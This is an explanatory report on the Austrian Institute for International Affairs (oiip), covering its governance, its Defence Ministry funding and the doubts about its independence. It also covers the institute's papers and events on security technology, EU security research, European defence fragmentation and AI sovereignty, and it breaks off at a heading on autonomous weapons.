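# The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) and its work on AI and security

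## What the institute is, who pays for it and who does the work

The Austrian Institute for International Affairs is a foreign-policy research institute in Vienna, founded in 1979. It is usually called oiip, the initials of its German name, Österreichisches Institut für Internationale Politik. Its researchers write about the Western Balkans, Turkey, the Middle East, China and the United States, and about extremism and migration. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a side subject that they have come to through European defence and security technology, meaning technology that states develop or buy for policing, border control, surveillance or defence. The institute also held public discussions on AI in 2025 and 2026 in Vienna, where Austria's Foreign Ministry leads the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

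Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The two categories only partly overlap. Software that sorts satellite images for analysts, for example, is military AI but doesn't attack anything, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

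### Legal form, leadership and size

The institute is legally a non-profit association, governed by its *Statuten des Vereins Österreichisches Institut für Internationale Politik*. Its purpose is research and teaching on international politics, which it may pursue through its own projects, commissioned research and consulting. Members elect a board every three years. The board appoints the director, adopts the budget and decides on research projects in agreement with the director.

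Wolfgang Petritsch, a former diplomat, is president of the board, according to the oiip's *Type of organization* page. His vice-presidents are Werner Fasslabend, Austria's defence minister for most of the 1990s, and Alma Zadić, a former justice minister. The institute also has an advisory board of nine scholars, mostly from political science, international relations and history, and none of them is a technologist. Claudia Aradau of King's College London, who writes on algorithms and security, was a member in 2024 but has since left. The advisory board is a weak check on the director, who proposes its members and chairs its meetings.

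Cengiz Günay has been director since April 2022. He works on authoritarian government, Islamism and the EU's policy towards its neighbours. He wrote in the oiip's *Annual 2022/23* that he took over from Saskia Stachowitsch and Christian Arthaber, who both moved to the Central European University. Several researchers left in the same year and five new people arrived.

The oiip is also small. Its *Team* page of October 2026 lists Günay, one office manager and eleven researchers, six of them at the junior grade of research associate. Another 17 people are affiliated researchers, most of whom work mainly elsewhere. Nobody on the page gives AI as an area of expertise.

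The institute places itself between academic and policy research. Its academic work includes journal articles and university teaching, and its policy work includes short papers with recommendations, briefings for officials and free public panels. Its mission statement also includes support for second-track diplomacy, unofficial talks among experts and former officials that run alongside negotiations between governments. Participants can try out a compromise that no government is yet willing to propose. In the Foreign and Security Dialogue, which the institute started in 2022 under Petritsch, experts, officials and members of parliament discuss current questions. This format is looser and does not accompany a negotiation.

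### Who pays

In its annual report for 2023, the oiip gave the following breakdown of its income.

| Source | Share of income, 2023 |
|---|---|
| University for Continuing Education Krems | 35% |
| Project income | 35% |
| Defence Ministry | 25% |
| City of Vienna | 5% |
| Membership fees and donations | about 0% |

Because Krems is a public university, public bodies covered about two thirds of the budget, not counting project grants. Those grants come from both public and private funders. The European Union pays for PARTES, a project on preventing violent extremism, and the Gerda Henkel Stiftung, a private German foundation, paid for a study of the reconstruction of Mosul. The institute's members, who formally own it, contribute very little.

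The interest of the University for Continuing Education Krems is fairly general. Its congratulatory notice, *45th anniversary Austrian Institute for International Affairs* (2024), describes a formal cooperation on European and international policy and on communicating science to policymakers.

The Defence Ministry's payments to the oiip are better documented, because members of parliament keep asking about them. In her answer to one such question as defence minister, Tanner (2020) put them at about €51,000 in 2001, €150,000 a year from 2012 to 2016 and €200,000 a year from 2017. In 2020 the ministry was paying three other institutes the same €200,000.

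In a later answer, Tanner (2026) gave a total of about €2,628,000 since 2013. Subtracting the sums already known up to 2020 leaves roughly €1.2 million for 2021 to mid-2026, which suggests that the yearly payment has stayed at €200,000 or a little more. If the same was true in 2023, a 25% share implies a total income of €800,000 to €900,000. This rough estimate combines two sets of figures.

In 2026 Tanner said the arrangement began in 2007. But in 2020 she had said it began in 2001 and had listed payments for 2001 and 2002, so 2001 must be right.

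### What the Defence Ministry buys

Tanner reported that the ministry pays the institute only for contracted work and gives it no subsidies. She explained that the institute supplies expertise in fields where it would be uneconomic for the ministry to keep its own. The present contract runs from 2025 to 2027 and covers about seven events a year. The institute also writes policy analyses, briefs and working papers as part of the cooperation.

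In *Arbeitsprogramm 2017*, Einem and Matyas (2017) agreed the year's services on behalf of the institute and the ministry. The ministry was paying for the researchers' advice as well as their papers. The institute was to deliver an overview of developments in its research fields every June and December, and to advise the minister and ministry staff on urgent questions at short notice, up to four times a year.

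Some of this work has covered topics close to military technology. In 2009 the ministry paid an extra €25,000 for a study and workshop on cybersecurity. The ministry's list of deliveries (Bundesministerium für Landesverteidigung, 2020) includes a 33-page working paper on the use of cyberspace in hybrid warfare, which combines military force with means such as sabotage and disinformation.

The Defence Ministry is the ministry that regularly pays the oiip. The Foreign Ministry, which runs Austria's disarmament diplomacy, is not among the partners in the institute's *Cooperations* list, though an ambassador, Gregor Kössler, sits on the board.

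### How far "independent" holds

The oiip calls itself "independent, non-partisan" in the mission statement of its 2024 annual report. A year earlier, the statement included only "independent".

In *NGO-Business*, Volker Reifenberger (2026), a member of parliament for the right-wing Freedom Party, wrote that people sometimes describe the institute as close to the Social Democrats, and he put 42 questions to Tanner about staff overlaps and public money. He offered no evidence for the description, though Caspar Einem, who signed the institute's 2017 work programme, had been a Social Democratic minister in the 1990s. But the present board also includes Fasslabend from the conservative People's Party and Zadić from the Greens, alongside Social Democrats such as Peter Jankowitsch and Muna Duzdar. It looks like a cross-section of Austria's political establishment, which raises a different concern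 from control by one party.

Dependence on the Defence Ministry seems the more serious doubt. The ministry supplies a quarter of the oiip's income and could seriously harm the institute by ending its contract. In 2020 Tanner wrote that the ministry had no list of criteria for choosing its partner institutes, and in the same answer she announced that it would not renew its contract with one of them, the Institut für Sicherheitspolitik. The ministry also evaluates what it receives from the oiip, and a former head of the ministry is vice-president of the oiip's board.

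Tanner's replies to Reifenberger do little to settle the matter. When he asked whether the ministry had checked for conflicts of interest, she said only, in general terms, that it examines each offer on its content. He also asked whether the ministry had published any studies or analyses from the cooperation, and whether there were any unpublished ones for internal use. She answered "no" to both questions. Since the institute writes papers under the contract and lists published ones in its annual reports, at least one of those answers is wrong. She also reported no complaints or signs of irregularities, but this is the ministry's own assessment of a contract it pays for. *Kooperationen des Bundesministeriums für Landesverteidigung mit Vereinen und Organisationen*, a report by Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof), provides outside scrutiny of the ministry's dealings with such bodies.

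The ministry has no formal say in who runs the institute, and three quarters of the institute's income comes from elsewhere. The institute can fairly be called independent in how it governs itself, but less so in how it chooses subjects, since the two sides have agreed work programmes year by year. The ministry's money, if it has any influence, probably affects which papers are written more than it affects their conclusions. This possibility is particularly relevant to the papers on European defence.

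The institute also has minor commercial ties. Johannes Leitner, managing partner of the political risk consultancy L&M PRISK, became an affiliated researcher in January 2026. The firm announced the affiliation in *Dr Johannes Leitner becomes affiliated researcher* (2026) and gave "synergies" between the two organisations as the goal.

### Where AI falls in the research programme

The oiip's *Key Research Areas* describes the institute's five research areas: security politics; Europe and the world; political regimes and foreign policy; multilateralism and geopolitics; and migration, transnationalism and diaspora. AI does not appear in their names or among the topics listed under them, so work on AI has to fit within these areas. Surveillance and border technology belong under security politics. Europe's competition with the United States and China over AI fits under Europe and the world, and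 a treaty on autonomous weapons would come under multilateralism, which covers international law.

The topics listed under security politics in 2023 included a closer match, "Security Technologies", but that entry disappeared in 2024. The institute dropped entries on anti-terror policy and on gender and security at the same time, so this looks like a general trimming of the list. Its description of the area still includes analysis of security "technologies" from the perspective of critical security studies, a school of research that examines who defines a threat, whose security counts and what follows from calling something a security matter. The institute says its topics vary from year to year with its projects and the expertise of its staff.

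Staff expertise may be the main explanation. The Defence Ministry's accounts of what it wanted from the institute fit this explanation. For 2014 the ministry, then abbreviated BMLVS, named cybersecurity and arms control among the useful fields. By 2020 the list no longer included arms control but did include "technology and security". Between those years, an arms-control specialist stepped down as the institute's academic director and the institute opened a research area on innovation. At an institute of a dozen people, a research field can depend on one or two researchers and end when they leave.

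### The people whose work touches technology or arms control

Christian Haddad coordinated the institute's research area on innovation, "Global Politics of Innovation", from 2016 until he left the staff in 2022. His work combines policy studies with science and technology studies, the social study of how research and technology come about. Clemens Binder studies European border policy and the politics of security technology, and his doctoral project was on the research and development behind the EU's border technology. Heinz Gärtner, one of the institute's first generation of researchers, works on arms control and European security and was its academic director from 2013 to 2016.

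None of the three is on the October 2026 list. Haddad and Gärtner were still affiliated researchers in the 2024 annual report. The institute's sources differ on Binder. He was on the staff in 2022, and in 2023 he was an affiliated researcher with a post at the University of Copenhagen's Center for Military Studies. The 2024 report doesn't list him as an affiliate, but in November 2025 the oiip still had a profile page that did. Most likely he had left by 2024 and nobody updated the page. The institute's most specialised work on security technology therefore comes from people who have since left.

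Three others who joined in 2022 remain at the institute. Loïc Simonet came from the Vienna-based Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). He works on European security and on conventional and nuclear arms control, and has also written on defence and technology. Thomas Eder, a China specialist, came from the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin. His fields include nuclear non-proliferation and the EU's attempts to depend less on other powers. Sophie Reichelt works on forced migration and EU border policy, and covers technology only where it relates to borders.

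Two current affiliates add some related expertise. Elke Schraik works on EU digital policy and technological sovereignty, the ability of a state or the EU to develop or obtain key technologies without depending on a power that could withhold them. Bernardo Mariani covers arms control, non-proliferation and China's security policy. Of everyone on the list, Schraik works in the field closest to AI, but she is not on the institute's research staff.

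## How the institute studies security technology

Two working papers best show how the institute approaches security technology. *Kritische Sicherheitsforschung* (Stachowitsch and Binder 2017) gives an overview of critical security studies. In the second paper, five years later, Binder used this approach to examine how the EU develops new technology for police and border guards. Both papers came out of the cooperation with the Defence Ministry, and the first began as a talk at the National Defence Academy in Vienna.

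### Three schools of critical security studies

Stachowitsch and Binder describe a loose family of approaches and say that scholars still dispute which ones belong to it. These approaches share the view that people constantly renegotiate what counts as a threat and who deserves protection, and that security is not a neutral good that a state can achieve objectively and supply from above. Critical researchers often start from individuals or marginalised groups, rather than from military strength and the survival of the state as traditional research does. A measure that makes the state safer may make some of those people less safe.

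The overview covers three schools, each named after a European city or town. The Copenhagen school, around Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Lene Hansen, studies language and images. Its main claim is that an issue becomes a security problem when someone successfully presents it as a threat to the existence of "us". This process, which the school calls securitisation, lifts the issue above ordinary politics and so helps to justify exceptional measures, including undemocratic ones.

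The Paris school gives less weight to speeches than to daily routine. Didier Bigo and others study what border guards, police and other security professionals do, and argue that these professionals' practices create feelings of insecurity across society. On this view, a new database check at a border could change who counts as suspicious even if no minister has announced a threat.

Ken Booth and Richard Wyn Jones of the Aberystwyth (or Welsh) school go further by defining security as human emancipation. They regard it as a condition of freedom, not something to trade off against it. They are therefore willing to call health or the environment a security issue if doing so brings attention and money. The other two schools are warier, because they think security language tends to set "us" against "them" and to favour military answers.

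Stachowitsch and Binder use the example of sexual violence in war to show that both sides have valid arguments. Women's organisations won international recognition of this violence partly by linking it to global and national security. But that link also made it possible to justify military interventions in the name of women's rights.

The paper doesn't apply the schools to a particular weapon or surveillance system, but a hypothetical case shows how they differ. Suppose an army buys software that scans drone footage and marks people as possible targets. A Copenhagen scholar would ask who had presented these people as a threat, and which normal limits that had removed. A Paris scholar would watch the operators to see whether they ever overrule the software and how its marks change their idea of suspicious behaviour. An Aberystwyth scholar would ask whether the people living where the drones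 fly are any safer.

The overview doesn't discuss AI. It comes closest in a passage on the shift from "threat" to "risk", where authorities collect and analyse data to anticipate a danger and manage it in advance. Predictive software follows the same logic. Stachowitsch and Binder criticise traditional research for treating technology mainly as a tool for carrying out policy. They cite work arguing that devices also make new ideas of security possible and reproduce the social conditions in which people built them.

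### How research money becomes security policy

Binder (2022), in *Forschung und Innovation als Sicherheitspolitik*, tests this idea on the EU's security research programmes, which fund the development of security technology. He asks in what sense research and development is itself a way of making security policy. He draws on official documents and at least 14 interviews. He anonymises the interviewees and cites them only indirectly, and some of his claims rest on a single conversation, so readers can't judge how widely officials share a given view.

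The EU spent more than €1.4 billion on security research under its seventh research framework programme and €1.7 billion under the next one, Horizon 2020, which supported 438 projects. The current programme, Horizon Europe, has €1.3 billion for such research. The European Commission estimates that the EU provides about half of all public funding for security research within the Union.

Binder's argument starts from "co-production", a concept he takes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. Political goals determine which technologies receive funding, and those technologies then change how authorities practise security. Research is therefore partly political, because some of the political decisions are made during it rather than beforehand.

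He then looks at who makes them. A special unit in the Commission's home affairs department gathers the wishes of operational bodies such as the EU police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. Member states negotiate the work programmes with the Commission in a committee, and their own police forces are the main users of the results. Companies received more than half of the funding under the seventh framework programme. The Commission and the member states later reduced companies' influence, and the Commission argued that it did not want to be a "guinea pig" for industrial research. Firms still take part in the projects and lobby through associations and advisory groups.

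These groups compete for influence, but Binder finds that they share certain beliefs, including that research should deliver "solutions" and that Europe needs technological sovereignty. He objects to the first, arguing that a programme built around solutions needs a steady supply of problems and so keeps reproducing the crises that justify its growth. This is the paper's boldest claim and probably its least well supported, since Binder shows that the programmes define problems in ways that suit technology, but not that they cause the problems to persist.

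Binder has better evidence of another belief. Several of his interviewees thought that technology made in Europe, even facial recognition and AI, would automatically respect fundamental rights. He argues that this belief lets officials treat discrimination as foreign to European values, and so avoid looking for it in their own projects.

### From a call for proposals to a border post

Binder's main example is border control, and part of it concerns AI. Frontex and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and visa databases, each have a research unit. These units pass on the needs of their operational colleagues and also promote technologies. In 2020, eu-LISA's unit published a report on the benefits of AI, and in 2021, Frontex's published one on AI in border control.

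The Commission turns such wishes into calls for proposals. Binder cites a Commission document from 2015 that presented AI-based devices as a way to assess the risk that individual travellers pose. The calls set narrow goals before any researcher applies and specify how many "end users", meaning security authorities, must join each consortium alongside companies and research institutes. Project members told Binder that close contact with these users was essential to success. The drawback, in his view, is that the researchers adopt the users' understanding of security. If border guards already regard certain travellers as risky, the project is likely to build that judgement into the device.

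Every project must include a work package on ethics, but Binder found that in most cases this work concentrates on data protection and rarely touches on discrimination. The developers of a risk-assessment tool could handle every personal record lawfully and still train the tool on biased data, so that it rates people with darker skin as threats more often. Some participants recognised this danger, yet they too relied on the idea that European technology complies with fundamental rights. In June 2021, at the public presentation of Andromeda, a data-sharing platform for border authorities, Binder heard the argument that ethics would mean more money. He concludes that ethics work mostly serves to legitimise the projects.

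Binder discusses AI in only a few passages of the paper, and he discusses drones at least as much. The projects he names as successes developed surveillance systems, data exchange and automated biometric border checks. He doesn't examine how any particular AI system works or how often it makes mistakes.

### What Binder recommends, and what has changed

Binder ends with five recommendations:

- Ethics work should go beyond data protection, for instance by making projects deal with discrimination.
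- The EU should strictly separate civil from military research.
- Projects should value the knowledge they produce as well as the devices, and broader calls would help.
- Authorities should coordinate from the research phase onwards so that useful results reach operations.
- The EU should make more use of national programmes such as Austria's KIRAS.

The second recommendation is notable in a paper written for a defence ministry. Binder argues that civil and military security follow different logics and that militarising civil research has little public acceptance. He also shows that the separation would be hard, because drones and similar technologies have both civil and military uses. His brief comparison with the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research and development, misdates the fund's budget of almost €8 billion, which covers 2021 to 2027, not 2017 to 2021.

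EU policy has since moved away from this advice. In 2025 the Commission proposed that Horizon Europe's successor, which will begin in 2028, be open to research projects with both civil and military uses.

The law on AI has moved closer to Binder's first recommendation. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, systems that authorities use to assess the security or migration risk of people entering the Union count as high-risk, and their providers must examine the training data for bias. But the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as military, defence and national security uses. A prototype in a research project may therefore stay outside the rules until someone tests it in real conditions or puts it into service, which is why the ethics work inside the projects remains important.

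### Is this of any use to a ministry?

An official choosing between two surveillance systems needs detection rates, prices and maintenance costs, which neither working paper supplies. She could fairly object that knowing how politicians came to describe migration as a threat does not help her choose.

Binder does, however, examine why authorities so rarely use equipment developed with public research funding. He cites a 2018 report by Frontex and the research organisation RAND Europe, which found that border research projects had little effect on practice for this reason. His interviewees said that projects take years, while security authorities often need something quickly. They also said that each country buys its own equipment under its own procurement strategy, and that even officials find it hard to trace what happens to a result after a project ends. A ministry could use these findings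 when deciding which projects to join or support.

Two of his claims are in some tension. He says that projects succeed when they fit existing security practice, but also that authorities don't use the results because the projects focus too narrowly on solutions. If the tools fit so well, one would expect more demand for them. Delay and procurement may explain why authorities don't use them, but then broader calls for proposals would do little to change that.

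A second answer, from the 2017 overview, is that if security is relative, a buyer has to ask whose security a system improves and who is harmed by its errors. The detection rate for one group of travellers can be much worse than the average for all travellers. The approach therefore helps a ministry write better requirements and decide whether it needs a system at all. The ministry would still need engineers to compare products, and the institute has none.

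### The research area on innovation

Both papers draw on science and technology studies, which was also Christian Haddad's field. His research area, "Global Politics of Innovation", was the institute's most explicit attempt to study technology as a subject in its own right, but little about it is documented. The oiip's 2024 annual report gives it one line in Haddad's biography and names no publications from it. Binder's biography in the 2017 paper mentions a related project, a lecture series on the internationalisation of science, technology and innovation. These titles suggest a focus on innovation policy in general and are not evidence of a research programme on AI.

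### Two talks on technology in war

The institute continued to invite outside speakers on military technology after Haddad and Binder left the staff. On 12 November 2024 Alexander Hug, deputy head of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine from 2014 to 2018, presented his book on ceasefire monitoring there. Loïc Simonet opened the event. The oiip's *Book presentation* notice (2024) announces the subject but doesn't summarise the talk.

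The mission relied heavily on technology. The Global Observatory (2021) reported that the mission had about 50 drones and 27 fixed cameras, and that its technical systems recorded most ceasefire violations. This was mainly because violations mostly happened at night, when vehicle patrols did not go out. In *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology*, Hug asks whether information from such devices is more trustworthy than reports from human monitors, and what the devices can achieve when the parties have little will to stop fighting.

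Kemp (2026) gives part of his answer in *Enabling Peace*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss-backed foundation. He cites Hug's finding that more information doesn't automatically make the parties comply with a ceasefire. They also need an agreed way to establish who broke it and to follow up. Without one, Kemp adds, technology merely reports bad behaviour in real time. He also notes that combatants attacked the mission's cameras and drones, perhaps to stop the observers from seeing. The value of the equipment depended on the political arrangements around it, which fits the institute's general approach.

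The second speaker, Christopher Fuller, a historian of US foreign policy at the University of Southampton, spoke on 17 December 2024 about the targeted killing of terrorists. The institute published a recording as a podcast. According to the summary in the oiip's *X Marks the Spot*, governments plan such strikes in secret but then publicise them, to stress their precision and to distinguish them from the indiscriminate violence of terrorists. Fuller also discussed Israel, which, in the summary's words, has "adopted and abused" this American style of presentation.

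Fuller later developed the theme in an article of his own, *The Visual Performance of Precision Lethality on Social Media* (2026). American special forces describe their work as "find, fix, finish", and Fuller adds a fourth stage, "flaunt". He argues that footage through a crosshair, with no bodies in view, can persuade the public that a strike was lawful and careful when nobody has shown that it was. But he also believes that the pursuit of precision has brought real, if uneven, restraint. His focus on footage is close to the Copenhagen school's interest in images.

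The article is about drones, guided weapons and publicity, not AI. Its warning would also apply to an army that released video to prove that an AI targeting system is accurate, because the army chooses which strikes to show. Fuller's example is Gaza, where the Israeli military published hundreds of strike videos and the monitoring group Airwars linked many of those strikes to significant civilian casualties.

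## Technological sovereignty and Europe's place in AI competition

Binder found that the officials and firms behind EU security research shared a belief that Europe needs technological sovereignty, and he studied its consequences. Two researchers at the institute, Loïc Simonet and Johannes Späth, have since taken up the more practical question of how much of this sovereignty Europe can have, Simonet in weapons and Späth in AI. Both wrote as part of the cooperation with the Defence Ministry.

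### Sovereignty, autonomy and self-sufficiency

Technological sovereignty concerns access to key technologies that no outside power can cut off. Strategic autonomy is the EU's ability to act in security and defence without relying on others, chiefly the United States. Self-sufficiency demands more than either because it means making everything at home.

AI chips show the difference between self-sufficiency, technological sovereignty and strategic autonomy. American firms such as Nvidia design the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. To be self-sufficient, the EU would have to design and make such chips itself, along with the machines and materials needed to produce them. It would have technological sovereignty if it had a second supplier that Washington could not cut off, or if it controlled something the United States needed enough to deter Washington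 from cutting off its supply. Strategic autonomy concerns Europe's ability to act, for example by sending troops to a nearby crisis without American help. If those troops relied on software running on American chips, Europe's lack of technological sovereignty would also limit its strategic autonomy.

### Europe's defence economy in 2023

In *The technical limits of the EU*, Simonet (2023) blames Europe's weakness in armaments mainly on fragmentation. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government exempt arms purchases from single market rules to protect its essential security interests. Governments use this exemption to shield their own manufacturers, which leaves 27 national markets instead of one, and countries pay several times over to develop similar weapons. In 2017 European countries operated 16 types of main battle tank and assault gun, while the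 United States operated two. Joint projects made up 18% of EU defence investment in 2022, about half the 35% that member states had agreed on.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led EU members to raise their defence spending from €214 billion in 2021 to €240 billion in 2022, but it did not make them more united. Governments rushed to buy what was available, and 78% of their purchases in 2022 and 2023 came from outside the EU, mostly from the United States. Poland, for example, ordered 1,000 tanks from South Korea. European firms were reluctant to expand their factories without long-term orders. Meanwhile, joint European spending on defence research and technology fell by €24 million to €237 million in 2022.

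Simonet recommends that member states plan their military needs together over many years, prioritise the most promising joint projects and invest more in research. He also wants closer coordination with NATO and, in the long run, a European Defence Union, which would probably require a change to Article 346. He found that the EU's existing funds had done little to change the structure of the market.

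Simonet mentions AI only once in the paper, when he welcomes a Franco-German plan for a tank accompanied by robots and AI. Although his subtitle includes "technological sovereignty", he recommends steady investment in "selected key technologies" without naming any. The paper therefore helps explain why Europeans buy weapons separately, but it contains almost nothing on whether their armies depend on American chips or software.

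Simonet's argument that a strong European arms industry would benefit Austria is also open to question. Austria spent 0.8% of its GDP on defence in 2022 and put a smaller share of its defence budget into investment than any other member state. He argues that it would nevertheless gain because it could choose among suppliers and, as a partner in joint projects, learn technical details that buyers of finished equipment never see. He takes this argument from the European arms manufacturers' own association and gives no example of a small country that has gained in this way.

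Simonet's paper has little in common with the critical approach of Stachowitsch and Binder. He treats security as something states produce with good equipment and sound planning. He quotes without objection EU leaders' 2022 call for closer links between civilian and military research. Binder had advised the same ministry to keep the two kinds of research strictly apart.

### What the EU has done since

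Defence spending has grown faster than the forecast Simonet cited, which was €290 billion a year by 2025. Member states had already spent €343 billion in 2024. In March 2024 the European Commission presented the defence industrial strategy he was waiting for, with a target that member states buy at least 40% of their equipment jointly by 2030. In 2025 the EU set up SAFE, which offers up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, mostly joint ones. At least 65% of a product's component costs must generally come from parts made in the EU or a few partner countries.

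These measures respond to the fragmentation that Simonet described, but it will take years to see whether they work. In *European By Default or European By Design?*, Faure (2025) found that European governments were still underusing cooperation between their arms industries even as they rearmed.

Europe still has no maker of advanced AI chips, and the EU has moved closer to the United States in this area. The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* reports that in June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and computing infrastructure. Membership may make supplies safer while relations with Washington are good, but it does not remove the dependence that technological sovereignty is supposed to avoid.

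### Two public discussions on AI

On 13 November 2025 the institute and the Austrian Research Association held a panel at the University of Vienna. The institute's announcement, *AI in Economy, Science, and Security* (2025), was subtitled "Has Europe Missed the Boat?" The speakers were Seamus Allen of the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin and Colonel Daniel Hikes-Wurm of the Austrian Armed Forces. The discussants were Philipp Koch of the research institute EcoAustria and Ronald Maier, a vice-rector of the university. The institute's podcast feed on Audible includes events from October and December 2025 but not this one, so how the panel answered the question remains unknown.

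The second discussion, an hour-long event at the institute on 25 June 2026, featured Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, and Alexander Klimburg, a specialist in cybersecurity and international affairs. According to oiip's *Disruption or Singularity?* (2026), they were to consider whether AI means profound economic and social disruption or a step towards a "singularity", in which machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence and then drive technological progress beyond human prediction and control. They were also to discuss surveillance, cybersecurity and conflict between states, and whether rules such as the EU AI Act are enough.

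The institute posed these questions, so they are not evidence of what Schneier or Klimburg said. One of them has a partial answer in law, because the AI Act exempts military and national security uses and therefore cannot be sufficient for armed conflict between states.

### Späth's paper on AI

The institute's most direct written treatment of AI, *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), followed in July 2026. In it, Späth argues that most states are preparing for the wrong contest. Späth works mainly on US foreign policy and the influence of large technology companies, and also on the security implications of new technologies.

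Späth begins with evidence that AI already matters in war. In February 2026, for instance, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. That figure doesn't show whether they chose the right targets. Späth also expects Ukraine to give up its rule that a human must confirm each drone strike, because jamming and speed leave too little time. He treats this as a matter of tactical survival and doesn't discuss the treaty on autonomous weapons that Austria is seeking.

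The main part of the paper describes the "AI stack", the layers of resources that a state needs to build and run advanced AI. The table summarises what Späth found about each layer.

| Layer | Who is strongest | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | China refines about 90% of rare earths | Looking for other suppliers |
| Chips | TSMC makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced chips | The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all the machines that print them |
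| Data centres | The US has about 75% of AI computing capacity, China 15% | About 5% |
| Models and data | American and Chinese companies | One leading developer, France's Mistral |
| Researchers | Mostly American companies | Trains many, but loses many to the US |

Some of these figures are old for such a fast-moving field. The TSMC estimate comes from a 2021 report, and the shares of computing capacity are from 2025. But the general picture of concentration doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

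ASML is Europe's strongest asset, but its machines contain American components, so Washington can press the Dutch government to refuse exports to China by threatening to withhold those components. The EU plans to at least triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, with €20 billion for very large AI facilities, but the programme has suffered repeated delays. Späth concludes that "managed dependence" on American cloud companies is the best outcome the EU can achieve in the next few years.

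Späth defines AI sovereignty as autonomous control over every layer of the AI stack, and concludes that almost no state can achieve it. That conclusion follows partly from his definition, which amounts to self-sufficiency. He instead recommends that states choose their suppliers, diversify where they can and negotiate the terms. A government that did this well enough that no single supplier could cut it off would have technological sovereignty in the more modest sense, so Späth disagrees less with those who call for sovereignty than it seems.

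Späth is fairly optimistic about states outside the United States and China because anyone can download and adapt open models. He cites research showing that these models catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A defence ministry could adapt an open model for logistics or image analysis without training its own from scratch.

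This argument has limits, some of which Späth admits. Companies might find a way to prevent distillation, which would undermine the plans of countries relying on open models. More capable models will probably also need more computing power to run, so access to data centres would matter more. He gives less attention to where the open models come from. He writes that American companies accuse mainly Chinese firms of distilling their models into open ones. A European state that relied on those firms would become less dependent on the United States but more dependent on China. It could keep the models it had already downloaded, but the Chinese firms could stop releasing new ones.

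Späth tells governments to decide which layers to secure, and which to concede and to whom. The paper's greatest weakness as policy advice is that he makes none of these difficult choices for Austria, even though he wrote it for the country's Defence Ministry.

### China and the Trend Reports

Thomas Eder's work on China barely covers AI, chips or export controls. The most closely related item is a discussion he moderated, published as a podcast in December 2025, on how China and the EU compete for critical raw materials in Latin America.

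The institute's yearly Trend Reports on the year ahead covered AI in warfare and border control in 2026. Günay, Metzner and Rauch (2026) drew on these reports for a broader analysis in *An age of Liminality*. They argue that political leaders are concentrating power in their own hands while lower levels of government delegate decisions to AI, on the mistaken assumption that technology is objective. Their example is the systems that screen travellers before a trip, including the EU's ETIAS, which they say have "largely outsourced" decisions to algorithms.

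This claim is too strong for ETIAS. Under the EU's rules, the system can approve an application automatically, but officials must examine any it flags, and only they can refuse one. The concern about bias still applies to which applicants the system flags.

Günay and colleagues also write that the "global AI race" is reshaping the balance of power more effectively than traditional diplomacy. They point to Gulf states that turn their capital into computing power, and to the use of AI in the war against Iran, but these examples don't show that the race has more effect than diplomacy. Three months later, Späth subtitled his paper "The Race That Isn't One", so the institute evidently has no common position on whether there is an AI race.

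### Whether Europe can lose a race

The claim that Europe has "missed the boat" on AI assumes a single contest with one finish. In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter dispute the most common version of that idea, the AI "arms race". In an arms race, unified states build weapons for their own security, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The researchers compared this description with 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU.

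Schmid and colleagues found that it fits badly. The governments write about the advantages of being first, but also about gains from shared standards. They describe networks of companies, ministries and universities rather than states acting alone. They want prosperity and status as well as security. On this point, Schmid and colleagues cite a 2024 article co-written by Christian Haddad, who once led the institute's research on innovation. The governments mostly present AI as a key technology for the economy, and only occasionally as a weapon.

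Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", in which rivals both compete and cooperate. They warn that talk of an arms race encourages governments to put speed before safety and leaves little room for optimism about arms control.

Their evidence has two weaknesses. The strategy papers they cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Such papers also show how governments wish to appear, which may differ from what they do. PEASEC, the authors' research group in Darmstadt, summarises the underlying study as finding that opportunities for cooperation exist "but are rarely used". The pressure on ASML looks much more like a struggle over relative advantage than shared innovation. There is also military rivalry. *Geopolitics*, the journal that published the study,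 later carried a forum, *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025), whose contributors reject the idea of a single AI arms race but see several overlapping ones, in fields such as nuclear deterrence and cyber warfare.

Späth and Schmid and colleagues both reject the idea that AI competition is one simple race, but they place Europe differently. Schmid and colleagues treat the EU as one of three competing technological powers. Späth sees only two, and places the EU among the countries that depend on them and compete for good terms. The distribution of computing capacity supports Späth's view, although few of the other dependent countries have a company as important to chipmaking as ASML.

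He is less convincing on the first group. Späth believes the United States and China are in a winner-takes-all contest, in which coming second does growing damage. But he also reports that the leading models perform about equally well and that open models catch up within months. If so, a lead is hard to keep, and coming second should do less damage than he claims. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. Späth could reply that even a few months' lead might decide a war, but he doesn't make that argument.

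The race metaphor can distort policy in countries other than the United States and China, even if it describes those two correctly. An essay from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that the metaphor makes national AI policy look like a choice between sides. Späth thinks that no one will seriously challenge American and Chinese dominance in computing capacity in the foreseeable future. Chatham House (2026) sees more room for other countries than Späth does, because more of them are building their own AI capabilities and "chokepoints", positions in the supply chain that others cannot easily avoid. Both could be right, since the Netherlands has a chokepoint but not much computing capacity. Europe could still lose out if a supplier cut it off and it had nothing to withhold in return.

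## Autonomous weapons: Austria's diplomacy and the institute's part in it

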